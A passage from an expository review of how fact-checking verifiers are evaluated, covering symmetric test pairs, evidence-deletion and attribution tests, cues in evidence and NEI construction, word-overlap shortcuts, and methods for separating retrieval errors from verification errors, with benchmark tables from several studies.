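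The scores of 56% to 59% in the table are well above the baseline of around 40%, so the evidence evidently did change many verdicts. But they are still far from showing that the verifiers compare claim and evidence. Even if every verifier got all the originals right, none would exceed about 69% on all 956 pairs, which is less than the 75% an additive model could reach.

Small differences in accuracy on a test set this size are weak evidence that one verifier is better than another. When Schuster and colleagues retrained BERT five times from different random starting points, its accuracy averaged 57.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Reweighting the training claims to weaken their cues raised the average to 61.6%.

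### How much of the drop comes from the invented evidence

Schmaltz and Beam report that their BERT-based verifier scored 60.8% on the 717 pairs. It was right 81.6% of the time when the claim was new and the evidence was the original Wikipedia sentence, but 50.4% of the time when the evidence was the rewritten sentence.

They suggest two reasons. Some edits change the kind of thing the evidence describes, such as turning a TV show into a music album, and a model that has stored the real facts may not follow the change. The edited sentences may also read unlike normal Wikipedia text. In one, Aristotle at seventeen or eighteen "missed the opportunity to join Plato's Academy in Athens and never visited the place".

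Schmaltz and Beam call 50.4% essentially no better than chance, and random guessing would score about the same. But a verifier that ignored the rewritten evidence and answered from real-world facts would get all of these pairs wrong. For example, it would reject the claim that Johnson never played for the Lakers even when the evidence supports it. So their verifier seems to have followed the rewritten evidence about half the time.

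*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) makes this kind of result easier to interpret by reporting both how often a model gives the verdict that fits the new evidence and how often it gives the original verdict. After an evidence swap on FEVER, these rates were about 46% and 23% for one of its models.

People handled the invented evidence well. Schuster and colleagues report that two annotators labelled 285 randomly chosen pairs, agreed with the dataset's labels in 94% of cases, and flagged typos or small grammatical errors in only 2%. So odd phrasing doesn't make the pairs unanswerable, though it may reduce a model's accuracy more than a person's. As with the made-up passage about Tom Hanks, the test is fair only for verifiers meant to rely on the evidence supplied.

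The way Schuster and colleagues chose the original pairs probably makes the drop in accuracy larger. They drew them at random from pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly, because they wanted to measure how much accuracy fell on the new pairs. NSMN is more likely to be right when the claim's wording points to the right label, and that wording points to the wrong label once the evidence is reversed.

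The researchers later released a version with new cases, split into 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing. Others can tune a model on the development pairs and report results on the test pairs, but these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Schmaltz and Beam's verifier got 70.8% on the new test split, ten points more than on the 717 pairs, which they attribute to original pairs in the split. *ProoFVer* (2021), a verifier that builds its verdict as a logical proof, reached 81.7% on the symmetric set. An additive model could not have reached that score if the set it used consists of complete groups of four.

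Neither version contains NEI cases, which Schuster and colleagues left out because they are easy to generate. When other verifiers received extra training on the symmetric pairs, their accuracy on ordinary FEVER fell by more than nine points, which *ProoFVer* attributes mainly to the missing label. More importantly, a verifier could do well on the symmetric set and still give confident verdicts when the evidence is insufficient to judge the claim.

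### Deleting part of the evidence

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed words or sentences from evidence that had been enough to settle a claim, then checked whether verifiers switched to "not enough information" (NEI).

They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer, always with gold evidence. VitaminC pairs claims with sentences from before and after factual edits to Wikipedia. Verifying a HoVer claim requires two to four sentences from different articles, and the dataset's second label, "not supported", covers both refuted and NEI claims.

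A program then deleted either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as a date, a number, an adverb or a subordinate clause. The deletion had to leave the text grammatical without reversing its stance on the claim. The researchers preferred deletion to substitution because a new word could itself influence the verdict.

Some deletions still leave enough evidence for a verdict, so people had to judge which ones mattered. The researchers used only cases that all three models had classified correctly with the full evidence. They sampled 1,000 deletions after which all three models still classified the evidence as sufficient, 1,000 after which all three predicted "not enough information" (NEI), and 1,000 on which the models disagreed. Three crowd workers then judged whether the remaining text was enough, without using their own knowledge. Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.81,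 higher than for FEVER's original labels.

When all three models answered NEI, people agreed in 972 of the 1,000 cases. When all three kept their verdict, people judged the evidence insufficient in 430. When the models split, people judged it insufficient in 823, so at least one model was usually missing a real gap in the evidence. The breakdown of the 430 cases shows where all three models were most often wrong together.

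| Dataset and deletion | All three models kept their verdict | People judged the evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer, whole sentence | 200 | 156 |
| FEVER, whole sentence | 200 | 119 |
| HoVer, part of a sentence | 200 | 55 |
| FEVER, part of a sentence | 200 | 51 |
| VitaminC, part of a sentence | 200 | 49 |

The researchers sampled equal numbers from each group, so these figures are not rates for deletions in general. They do show that keeping the verdict is often justified, because in the other 570 cases the deleted text was irrelevant or was repeated in the rest of the evidence. Deleting text at random and counting unchanged verdicts will therefore overstate the problem.

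The models had more trouble noticing missing sentences than missing phrases. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that this is because the models struggle to combine facts from several sentences. When a phrase was missing, the models recognised the gap in 63% of cases if it was a date but only 21% if it was an adverb. For example, one claim in FEVER is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. If "heavily" is removed from the evidence, the remaining text establishes only that he revised it, but still matches every other word of the claim.

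ALBERT was best at noticing insufficient evidence, but it was also the most likely to answer NEI when enough evidence remained. BERT showed the opposite pattern. A verifier can improve on the insufficient-evidence cases simply by answering NEI more often, so a score on those cases alone is not very informative. Macro-F1, which covers both kinds of case, ranged from 58 to 69 across the models and datasets, for cases on which every model had scored 100 before the deletion.

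The researchers also gave the models these claims with no evidence. On FEVER and VitaminC, the models still gave a verdict other than NEI in fewer than 4% of cases. On HoVer, BERT did so in 36%. Yet on FEVER, the same models often kept their verdict when only the crucial part of the evidence was removed. They had apparently learned to predict NEI when the evidence field was empty, but a related sentence was enough for them to give the original verdict. For example, BERT predicted "supported" for the claim that Celine Dion's album *Unison* was originally released by Atlantic Records when the only evidence was a sentence giving the album's original release date.

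Shared words probably explain part of this. In FEVER, the overlap between claim and evidence averages 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted ones and 54% for NEI, so high overlap is a cue that the evidence is sufficient. The models did better when the researchers replaced the evidence with the closest match from another claim, correctly answering NEI in 82% to 85% of those cases on FEVER. A test that only supplies unrelated passages is therefore too easy.

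Training on contrastive data made from such deletions reduces these errors. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) finds that large language models make them too, often keeping their verdict after the supporting evidence is removed.

### Attributing the verdict to individual passages

Deleting one passage can mislead when another contains the same fact, because the verdict stays the same whichever of the two is deleted. Attribution methods address this by deleting many combinations of passages and estimating how much each passage contributes to the verdict. *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking* (Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) applies two of these methods, LIME and SHAP, to verifiers.

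LIME and SHAP both keep the claim fixed and record the verifier's output on different subsets of the evidence. LIME fits a weighted sum to these outputs, while SHAP estimates the average change in the output when a passage is added to a set of others. Both approximate the prediction as the sum of the passages' contributions plus a constant that is not attributed to any passage.

An invented example with two passages shows what SHAP adds. The numbers are the probability that the verifier answers "supported".

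| Passages supplied | Verifier that needs both | Verifier that needs either one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP score for each passage | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting either passage alone from the full set does not change the second verifier's verdict, which could suggest that it uses neither. SHAP gives both passages credit, but it also gives them the same scores for the first verifier, which behaves quite differently. The single-deletion results are therefore still needed to tell the two verifiers apart.

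Bussotti and colleagues tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa, the 70-billion-parameter language model LLaMA 3.1, and GFCE, a smaller model trained to give verdicts and explanations together. The claims came from FEVEROUS, SciFact, AVeriTeC and FM2, a dataset of claims that players of an online game wrote to be hard to check. The evidence included irrelevant passages, which let the researchers see whether the verifiers gave more weight to the useful ones. On average the verifiers did, except when they answered "not enough information" (NEI).

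The results also differed by verdict. On the version of FEVEROUS without NEI, useful evidence contributed most when RoBERTa predicted "refuted". When it predicted "supported", only the constant was clearly different from zero. Bussotti and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may predict "supported" by default when it finds nothing to refute the claim. Neither overall accuracy nor a symmetric score would reveal this default. However, the search component found only 36% of the gold evidence for this dataset, so in many cases RoBERTa may have had little useful evidence.

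On AVeriTeC, the constant dominated RoBERTa's output for every verdict. The constant includes both any reliance on the claim and any general preference for one label, so a claim-only test is still needed to measure how well the claim's wording alone predicts the verdict. LLaMA's verdicts seemed to depend more on the evidence and to draw on more of it. That result is tentative because the researchers were limited to 100 evidence subsets per claim for LLaMA, compared with 500 for the other models.

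Attribution also provides a check on verifiers' explanations. GFCE marks each passage as useful or irrelevant, but LIME and SHAP scores, with a cut-off tuned on 100 training claims, matched the human labels better than GFCE's marks in 13 of 15 comparisons. Language models that list their useful passages often choose well, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on four of the five dataset versions. Bussotti and colleagues point out that a good list doesn't establish that the model based its verdict on those passages.

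A high contribution also doesn't show that the verifier compared the passage with the claim. The additive model from the Magic Johnson example would give the sentence about the Giants a large contribution, always towards "supported". Running the attribution on both claims in a symmetric group would expose this, since the sentence should push one claim towards "supported" and the other towards "refuted".

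## Cues in the evidence that give away the verdict

Evidence can give away a verdict, just as a claim's wording can. To measure how much, researchers train an evidence-only classifier, a model given the evidence without the claim. They compare its score with the scores the same model gets from the claim alone and from the claim and evidence together.

### The evidence-only test

Hansen and colleagues ran this test on the PolitiFact and Snopes claims in *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019). The PolitiFact set has 13,581 claims with six ratings, none of which covers more than a fifth of the claims. The Snopes set has 5,069 claims with five ratings, and 64.3% of them are false. The evidence for each claim is the ten snippets that Google returned for a search of the claim, excluding results from the site that had checked it.

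The trained models were a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote) using word counts, an LSTM (an older type of neural network that processes words in order), and BERT. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

| Model | Snopes: claim | Snopes: evidence | Snopes: both | PolitiFact: claim | PolitiFact: evidence | PolitiFact: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
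| LSTM | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| BERT | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |

Random guessing in proportion to the labels would score about 0.20 on Snopes and 0.17 on PolitiFact, so all of these models learned something. Evidence alone matched or beat the claim and evidence together in five of the six comparisons. Most of the gaps are smaller than 0.01 and could be noise, but they show that adding the claim hardly helped. Accuracy would be misleading here, because answering "false" to every Snopes claim would be right 64.3% of the time, more often than any of the models.

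The only large gap is for BERT on PolitiFact, which scored 0.359 with the evidence alone and 0.292 with both texts, close to its claim-only score of 0.282. When Hansen and colleagues removed snippets from the input of the BERT model that received both texts, its score barely fell, whereas the random forest and the LSTM got much worse. This BERT model apparently relied on the claim and neglected the evidence. An evidence-only score therefore has the same limitation as a claim-only score.

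A classifier that sees only the evidence can't verify claims, so it can succeed only if the evidence for true claims differs systematically from the evidence for false ones. This is quite likely when the evidence comes from a web search, because the claim was the query and its truth affects which pages exist and how they are written. Hansen and colleagues point out that such a model depends on the search engine, so the model's accuracy could change if the engine starts working differently.

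Much of the signal on PolitiFact comes from leaked evidence, meaning snippets that repeat a published fact-check. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) reports that an evidence-only BERT scored 0.585 with leaked snippets and 0.259 with unleaked snippets for the same claims.

The tone of the snippets may also contribute. Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in *Are Current Models "Fact-Checking" or "Gut-Checking"?*, retrained BERT on text reduced to nouns, verbs and adjectives. On Snopes, BERT had scored 0.003 lower with the claim and evidence together than with evidence alone, but after this change it scored 0.046 higher. On PolitiFact, it scored higher with evidence alone whatever they removed. The Snopes result is weak support because the scores with the claim and evidence together were only 0.28 to 0.34, and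 the researchers had merged the ratings into three labels, so random guessing would score about 0.33.

### How datasets supply evidence for NEI claims

NEI claims have no gold evidence, but a verifier still needs input text for them in training, so dataset builders have to choose that text.

For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues tried two ways of choosing sentences to pair with NotEnoughInfo claims, which have no gold evidence. They picked either a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that their search component ranked closest to the claim. In a test with gold evidence for the supported and refuted claims, the verifier trained on random sentences was more accurate (88.00% versus 80.82%). In the full system, where the verifier had to work with retrieved sentences, training on sentences from the nearest page gave higher strict accuracy (32.57% versus 23.53%).

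A real search usually returns text related to the claim. A verifier that has only seen unrelated text labelled "not enough information" (NEI) tends to treat related text as support or refutation. Using random sentences as NEI evidence therefore made the verifier appear better when tested alone but made the whole system worse.

Annotators with scientific training decided which SciFact examples were NEI. In *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), claim writers worked from sentences in scientific papers that cite another paper, without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Other annotators then compared each claim with that abstract and found evidence in 63% of cases. The remaining abstracts are usually relevant to the claim but don't settle it. *SciFact-Open* (2022), a version with a larger search task, counts every abstract as NEI for a claim unless it is marked as evidence, so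 the label also covers abstracts on unrelated subjects.

### Training on five kinds of NEI evidence

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested how this choice affects what a verifier learns. Their protocol, NEI-CAP, keeps a record of the method behind each NEI example. They made five versions of SciFact with comparable supported and refuted examples but different evidence for the NEI claims:

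- **Placeholder:** an empty field or a fixed marker that stands for missing evidence.
- **Random passage:** text from an unrelated claim or document.
- **Predictable position:** sentences that don't settle the claim, taken from predictable places in a document.
- **Near-miss:** a passage that shares many words with the claim and ranks high in a keyword search (BM25), but doesn't settle it.
- **Cited text:** text from a paper cited for the claim, but not the sentences that would settle it.

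Each test set had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI examples. The main verifier was DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. The researchers trained it separately on each of the five versions and tested each trained model on all five. The table gives the F1 score for the NEI label alone, averaged over three training runs.

| Training evidence for NEI | Placeholder | Position | Random | Near-miss | Cited text |
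|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Predictable position | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random passage | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited text | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The verifier trained on placeholders scored 1.000 on placeholders but 0.000 on the near-miss and cited-text test sets, where it never predicted NEI. These scores were the same for RoBERTa and SciBERT (a BERT model pretrained on scientific papers) in all five of their training runs. A benchmark that uses the same method for its training and test data gives only a score like those on the diagonal of this table, where the easiest methods look best.

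Some near-misses and cited passages could contain evidence that the construction rules missed, so two annotators checked 250 of them. They found that 27 settled the claim, 14 by supporting it and 13 by refuting it. The researchers also set aside 28 others, mostly because they were off topic. That left 195 hard cases, 54 of them in the held-out test data.

The next table shows the share of those 54 cases that each verifier correctly labelled NEI (recall). It includes verifiers trained on mixtures and the language model Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers tested with a prompt alone and after further training (fine-tuning).

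| Training evidence for NEI | DeBERTa | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No task training, prompt only | not tested | 0.963 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Predictable position | 0.000 | not tested |
| Random passage | 0.216 | not tested |
| Cited text | 0.679 | not tested |
| Near-miss | 0.691 | not tested |
| Mixture of placeholder, position and random | 0.178 | not tested |
| Mixture of near-miss and cited text | 0.770 | 0.900 |
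| Mixture of all five | 0.915 | 0.856 |

DeBERTa trained on placeholders labelled none of the 54 hard cases "not enough information" (NEI). It labelled 87% of them "supported" and the rest "refuted", and gave NEI an average probability of only 1.3%. Training on random passages of real text instead raised recall to only 0.216.

The 54 cases are enough to distinguish placeholder training from near-miss training. The 95% confidence interval for placeholder training goes up to 0.066, while the interval for near-miss training runs from 0.593 to 0.790. The cases are too few to show whether near-misses are better training material than cited text. Verifiers trained on near-misses or cited text also had an advantage, because the 54 cases came from those two methods.

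As in the deletion tests, answering NEI too often raises recall on NEI cases. The verifier trained on cited text found far more of the hard NEI cases than the one trained on random passages, but its macro-F1 over all three verdicts on the full near-miss test set was lower (0.357 compared with 0.474).

### Length as a shortcut

Qiu and colleagues attribute these failures to cues such as missing text, position and changes of topic. Their figures suggest that length explains a good part of the pattern. A placeholder has two tokens (roughly, words). The average lengths of the test sets imply that the predictable-position passages have about 22, while the evidence for supported and refuted claims has about 265. Random passages average 182 tokens and the human-checked hard cases 217. A verifier that answered NEI whenever the evidence was very short would do well on placeholders and predictable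 positions and fail on everything else, as the placeholder-trained DeBERTa did.

The study's results on shorter passages support this explanation. The annotators also checked 114 cases in which the insufficient evidence came from the same document as the decisive evidence, with passages averaging 24 tokens. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa, which had found none of the long hard cases, found 89.8% of these. RoBERTa found about half and SciBERT none, so SciBERT may have learned to recognise the marker itself.

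These 114 claims also came with their decisive evidence, so it is possible to check whether a verifier was answering NEI to everything. After training on predictable positions, SciBERT would look perfect if tested only on the insufficient passages, because it correctly answered NEI for all 114. When given the decisive evidence for the same claims, it was right only 0.6% of the time.

### Mixed training and a fine-tuned language model

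Mixing kinds of NEI evidence in training helps if the mixture includes hard kinds. With all five kinds, DeBERTa found 91.5% of the hard cases. Its F1 for NEI was still about 0.90 on the three easy kinds and 0.80 on near-misses and cited text. The mixtures combine several training sets, so some of the improvement may come from more training examples.

To control for this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on sets of 831 examples that were identical except for the evidence given for NEI claims. Before fine-tuning, Qwen found 96.3% of the hard cases, partly because it answered NEI too often (45.3% of the time in the main tests, where 34.5% would have been correct). After fine-tuning on placeholders, it found only 1.1%, although it still recognised every placeholder. A small amount of badly constructed training data was enough to remove the model's ability to recognise insufficient evidence.

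Fine-tuning on all five kinds lowered recall to 0.856, but the model's verdicts were then distributed almost exactly as they should be, and its F1 for refuted claims rose from 0.532 to 0.795. These results cover one language model on one dataset. Qiu and colleagues had planned to include Llama 3.1, but its answers changed too much with the order of the verdicts in the prompt.

### Shared words as a cue for "supported"

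Most of the errors on near-misses, which share many words with the claim, were false "supported" verdicts. In FEVER, too, word overlap between claim and evidence is highest for supported claims. A verifier can exploit this by treating closely matching wording as proof.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, looked at how often benchmarks require more than matching text. They used LLMAggreFact, which combines nine datasets of claims and source documents, labelled as supported or not. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, wrote out its reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 examples. The researchers kept the 24,100 reasoning traces whose verdict matched the dataset's label, reviewed 1,000 examples by hand and identified six patterns:

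- **Direct extraction:** a passage states or contradicts the claim, in the same or similar words.
- **Nuance and implication:** the document supports the claim without stating it outright.
- **Absence of evidence:** the document lacks the information needed.
- **Synthesis:** the answer depends on several parts of the document.
- **Scope mismatch:** the claim is broader or narrower than the document, or adds something to it.
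- **Step-by-step checking:** the claim describes a procedure or sequence, which the model checks in order.

Direct extraction was by far the most common, with 27,988 instances. That is more than the number of traces, so the count can't be read as a share of claims. Step-by-step checking didn't exceed about 0.9% in any dataset, but the datasets otherwise differed a lot. About half of the examples from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, needed synthesis, and absence of evidence ranged from under 1% there to over 70% in FactCheck-GPT.

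Direct extraction is often a good way to verify a claim. One claim in the study, about cleaning before a medical examination, repeats a sentence from the document word for word. Any careful reader would accept it, but so would a program that only counts shared words. Because such examples dominate these datasets, a high score can't rule out that a model takes shortcuts, though their dominance doesn't prove that it does.

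Rao and Callison-Burch trained a one-billion-parameter verifier on the traces and sorted its errors into five types, plus arithmetic errors for mathematical claims. Their main figures have different denominators, so the rows below are not directly comparable.

| Claims | Most common errors | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| LLMAggreFact | Word overlap 5.3%, failure to combine evidence 4.6% | All examples |
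| SciFact | Excessive caution 41.4%, negation or time 32.8% | Errors |
| Mathematical claims | Arithmetic 43.2%, excessive caution 25.0%, failure to combine evidence 22.7% | Errors |

The remaining type is an invented justification, where the model confidently gives reasons that the document doesn't support. In a typical word-overlap error, the model accepted a claim about a football manager's view of a penalty because the claim shared phrases with the match report, which didn't support it. On SciFact, the model most often made the opposite error, rejecting claims unless the abstract stated every detail.

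The study relies on traces from a single model, and another model might describe its reasoning differently. The researchers also discarded about 21% of the examples because GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label. Some of those labels may be wrong, but others probably belong to harder claims, and removing those would make the benchmarks look easier than they are. A written trace also may not match how a model reached its verdict. In one of the paper's examples, the small verifier writes that 100°C equals 100°F, then that it equals 212°F, and ends with the right answer.

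Larger models make a related mistake when a false claim's most prominent statement is supported. For *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such claims, each with an error in a less obvious part. Finding the error usually requires combining two sentences of a clinical trial report, two columns of a table or two trends in a chart. People then removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims about charts but only 60.6% of the new ones. GPT-5.4 rejected 92.5% and 87.7% respectively, but it also rejected 44% of the true claims about charts, so its better result may partly reflect a general tendency to reject claims.

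Shared words are probably only part of the explanation. When Liu and colleagues gave the models a list of the relevant facts, accuracy on the new claims didn't improve consistently. It improved when they also explained how the facts fit together. The models seem to have had trouble combining facts, and seem to have accepted claims because the most visible part was right. Prompting Gemini to check more strictly made it reject more false claims, but also more true ones.

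### Auditing the evidence side of a dataset

An audit of these cues needs three measurements.

1. **Evidence-only score.** Train the same model on the evidence alone, the claim alone and both, using the same split, and compare the macro-F1 scores with random guessing. If the evidence-only score is high, read some of the examples that the classifier got right and look for published verdicts, emotional language or unusual formatting. Then repeat the test without the NEI examples. If the score falls to chance, the cue was probably in how the dataset supplied evidence for NEI claims.

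2. **Length and overlap by label.** For each verdict, calculate the average length of the evidence and the share of the claim's words that appear in it. An evidence-only classifier can't detect overlap, because it never receives the claim. A simple classifier trained on just these two numbers shows how far they predict the verdict. Human checking doesn't remove such cues: with a few surface features like these, Qiu and colleagues could tell their short hard cases from the long ones with 99.7% accuracy, although annotators had confirmed both as NEI.

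3. **Results by type of NEI evidence.** Report recall separately for each method of making NEI examples, including the lowest result, and state which methods the training data used. Placeholders are useful as a control but don't count as evidence of skill. At least one type should resemble what the search component really returns when it fails, and people should check a sample, since 10.8% of the supposed hard cases in NEI-CAP turned out to settle the claim. Alongside recall, give the share of NEI cases that the verifier called "supported" and its accuracy on claims with decisive evidence, which would expose a verifier that answers NEI to everything.

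## Finding which errors come from evidence retrieval

Researchers chose the evidence in most of the tests so far, but a full fact-checking system relies on a search component, which may give the verifier passages that don't settle the claim.

### How searches fail

The search often finds nothing relevant. When Thorne and colleagues checked 961 errors by their first FEVER system, the search had found no correct evidence in 58.27% of them. The verifier had received suitable evidence and misjudged it in only 13.84%. That system searched by matching words, which works badly when claims and sources use different wording. Usmanova and colleagues describe a search that returned an unrelated paper on sea-surface temperature for a social media post about ice caps "disappearing fast".

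A search can also find one part of the evidence and miss the rest. About 17% of FEVER claims need more than one sentence, and 12% need sentences from different pages. In a made-up example from Pavlíček and colleagues, checking the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search for the claim's words may well miss it. Their verifier reads at most eight passages, so a passage added by a second search may push out one that is needed.

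Some retrieved passages look relevant but concern the wrong entity or date. *R2VC* (2026), which describes a modular fact-checking system, lists retrieving a different entity with a similar name as the most common retrieval failure in its error categories. The FEVER claim "David Beckham was with United" is prone to this mistake because Wikipedia has pages on many Uniteds, including an airline. An outdated page can be worse than an irrelevant one because it may support the opposite verdict, as in the Simona Halep example.

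Some apparent retrieval errors are scoring errors, because annotators missed valid evidence. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an annotator with no time limit marked 34 sentences as evidence, most of them film listings. Ordinary annotators, whose guideline was two to three minutes per claim, would probably have stopped much earlier. A system gets no credit for returning a valid sentence that annotators missed.

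Leaked evidence is the reverse problem, where the search returns a fact-check of the claim being tested and the verifier only has to copy its verdict.

### How a shortcut hides failed searches

An invented system shows how label accuracy can conceal all this. Every claim in the test is either supported or refuted, and the search finds complete evidence for 60% of them. The verifier is right 90% of the time with that evidence and 40% of the time without it, so its label accuracy is

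0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70

If the verifier then learns a wording cue that raises its accuracy without evidence to 65%, label accuracy rises to 80% even though the search has not improved. The table compares this with two other changes to the same system.

| Invented system | Evidence found | Right without evidence | Label accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 40% | 70% | 54% |
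| Verifier learns a wording cue | 60% | 65% | 80% | 54% |
| Search improves | 80% | 40% | 80% | 72% |
| Verifier answers NEI without evidence | 60% | 0% | 54% | 54% |

Label accuracy rises by the same ten points whether the model learns the cue or the search improves. Only strict accuracy, which requires the right evidence as well as the right label, distinguishes the two. As long as the search finds evidence for 60% of claims, strict accuracy can't exceed 54%, and it would be lower if some of those evidence sets were missing a sentence.

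The verifier in the last row follows its instructions and reports when evidence is missing, yet it has the lowest label accuracy of the four.

### One model, three evidence conditions

Researchers separate retrieval errors from verification errors by running the same model and prompt on the same claims three times: with no evidence, with the retrieved evidence and with the gold evidence. Errors that remain with gold evidence come from the verifier or from faulty labels. The improvement from retrieved to gold evidence shows how much a perfect search could add. Comparing the results with retrieved evidence to those with no evidence shows how much the actual search contributes.

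The gap between gold and retrieved evidence is not a measure of how often the search fails. In the invented system, gold evidence would raise accuracy from 70% to 90%. After the verifier learns the cue, the gain is only ten points, although the search still misses 40% of the claims. The no-evidence score corrects for this. If a failed search leaves the verifier exactly where it would be with no evidence, then

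share of claims with evidence found = (retrieved − none) / (gold − none)

For the original system this gives (70 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.6, and with the cue it gives (80 − 65) / (90 − 65) = 0.6. In practice, bad passages often mislead a verifier, and then the formula no longer works. A result below zero suggests that this has happened.

If NEI claims get an empty evidence field in the gold condition, the model can recognise them by that alone, as the placeholder-trained verifiers did. Dropping NEI claims or reporting them separately avoids this problem. Gold evidence may also be tidier than anything a search could return. In AVeriTeC it consists of questions and answers that annotators wrote for each claim, so a verifier given the results of a perfect web search would probably still score lower than one given the gold evidence.

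### Results on four benchmarks

Usmanova and colleagues applied this diagnostic in August 2026 in a comparison across AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateFEVER and ClimateCheck. ClimateCheck pairs social media posts about the climate with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts. The models ranged from random guessing to AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, the winner and runner-up of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition.

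The claim-only results are the baseline for systems that retrieve evidence. The gains over chance reported earlier, from 6.5 points of macro-F1 on SciFact to 26.7 on ClimateCheck, came from a logistic regression on word counts. On ClimateCheck, that classifier was right 60.2% of the time without any evidence, compared with 37.0% for SANCTUARY and 39.7% for AIC CTU, which both searched for evidence. The classifier had an advantage because it trained on ClimateCheck's own claims, while the two competition systems were built for other data. Even so, the two systems' scores alone don't show how well a claim's wording predicts its label.

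Two versions of the language model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, judged the claims under all three conditions. The first two columns of figures show accuracy in per cent, and the others show changes in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Claim only | Retrieved evidence | Change from retrieved evidence | Further gain from gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, 8B | 31.0 | 52.6 | +21.6 | +16 |
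| AVeriTeC, 70B | 64.0 | 70.8 | +6.8 | +14 |
| SciFact, 8B | 46.0 | 46.3 | +0.3 | +19 |
| SciFact, 70B | 47.0 | 47.3 | +0.3 | +18 |
| ClimateFEVER, 8B | 39.0 | 42.9 | +3.9 | +20 |
| ClimateFEVER, 70B | 24.0 | 44.2 | +20.1 | +22 |
| ClimateCheck, 8B | 52.6 | 28.2 | −24.4 | +14 |
| ClimateCheck, 70B | 53.9 | 34.5 | −19.4 | +15 |

Gold evidence added 14 to 22 points in every setting, and Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. This conclusion applies to the basic keyword search they used, whose top five results contained about 21% of the gold documents on SciFact and 6% on ClimateCheck. AIC CTU's search found 73% of the gold documents on SciFact, so a system with better search would gain less from gold evidence on that dataset.

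Part of a large gain from retrieved evidence may also come from correcting a model's bias toward one label, as it did for the 70B model on ClimateFEVER. Given only the claims, this model scored 24.0%, about the same as random guessing, and labelled more than 85% of them "refuted", when fewer than 20% are. Adding evidence raised its score by 20 points.

On ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence made the models' verdicts worse. The claims and their gold abstracts share few words, with an average overlap of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half the figure for SciFact or AVeriTeC. A keyword search therefore returns mostly irrelevant abstracts, which seem to have caused the models to misjudge claims they would otherwise have got right.

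The loss is more certain for the 8B model than for the 70B model. With retrieved evidence, the 70B model has a macro-F1 of 32.0 in the paper's main results, but its F1 scores for the three labels average 49.9. Its claim-only macro-F1 was 44.8, so the evidence lowered the score by the first figure and raised it by the second. For the 8B model, both sets of figures show a clear loss.

A poor search can't be the whole explanation either. If the gain from gold evidence is added to each model's score with retrieved evidence, the 8B model reaches about 42% and the 70B model about 50%, both still below their scores with the claim alone. These sums are rough because the researchers measured the two changes against slightly different keyword searches. Either the models failed to understand the right abstracts, or some of the labels are doubtful, or the wording of ClimateCheck's claims predicts its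 labels better than the evidence does.

### Claude Opus 4.8 and the fall to 38.1%

The researchers repeated the test with a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples of two datasets.

| Evidence condition | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Gold | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, Claude got 51 claims right with no evidence, 24 with retrieved evidence and 55 with gold evidence. The drop with retrieved evidence is too large to be explained by the small sample, since the 95% intervals are roughly 70% to 89% without evidence and 27% to 50% with retrieved passages. Gold evidence improved on no evidence by only four claims, and by one on ClimateCheck, so those gains could easily be noise. The formula for the share of claims with evidence found gives −6.8 on AVeriTeC, so the retrieved passages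 changed verdicts that Claude would have got right without them.

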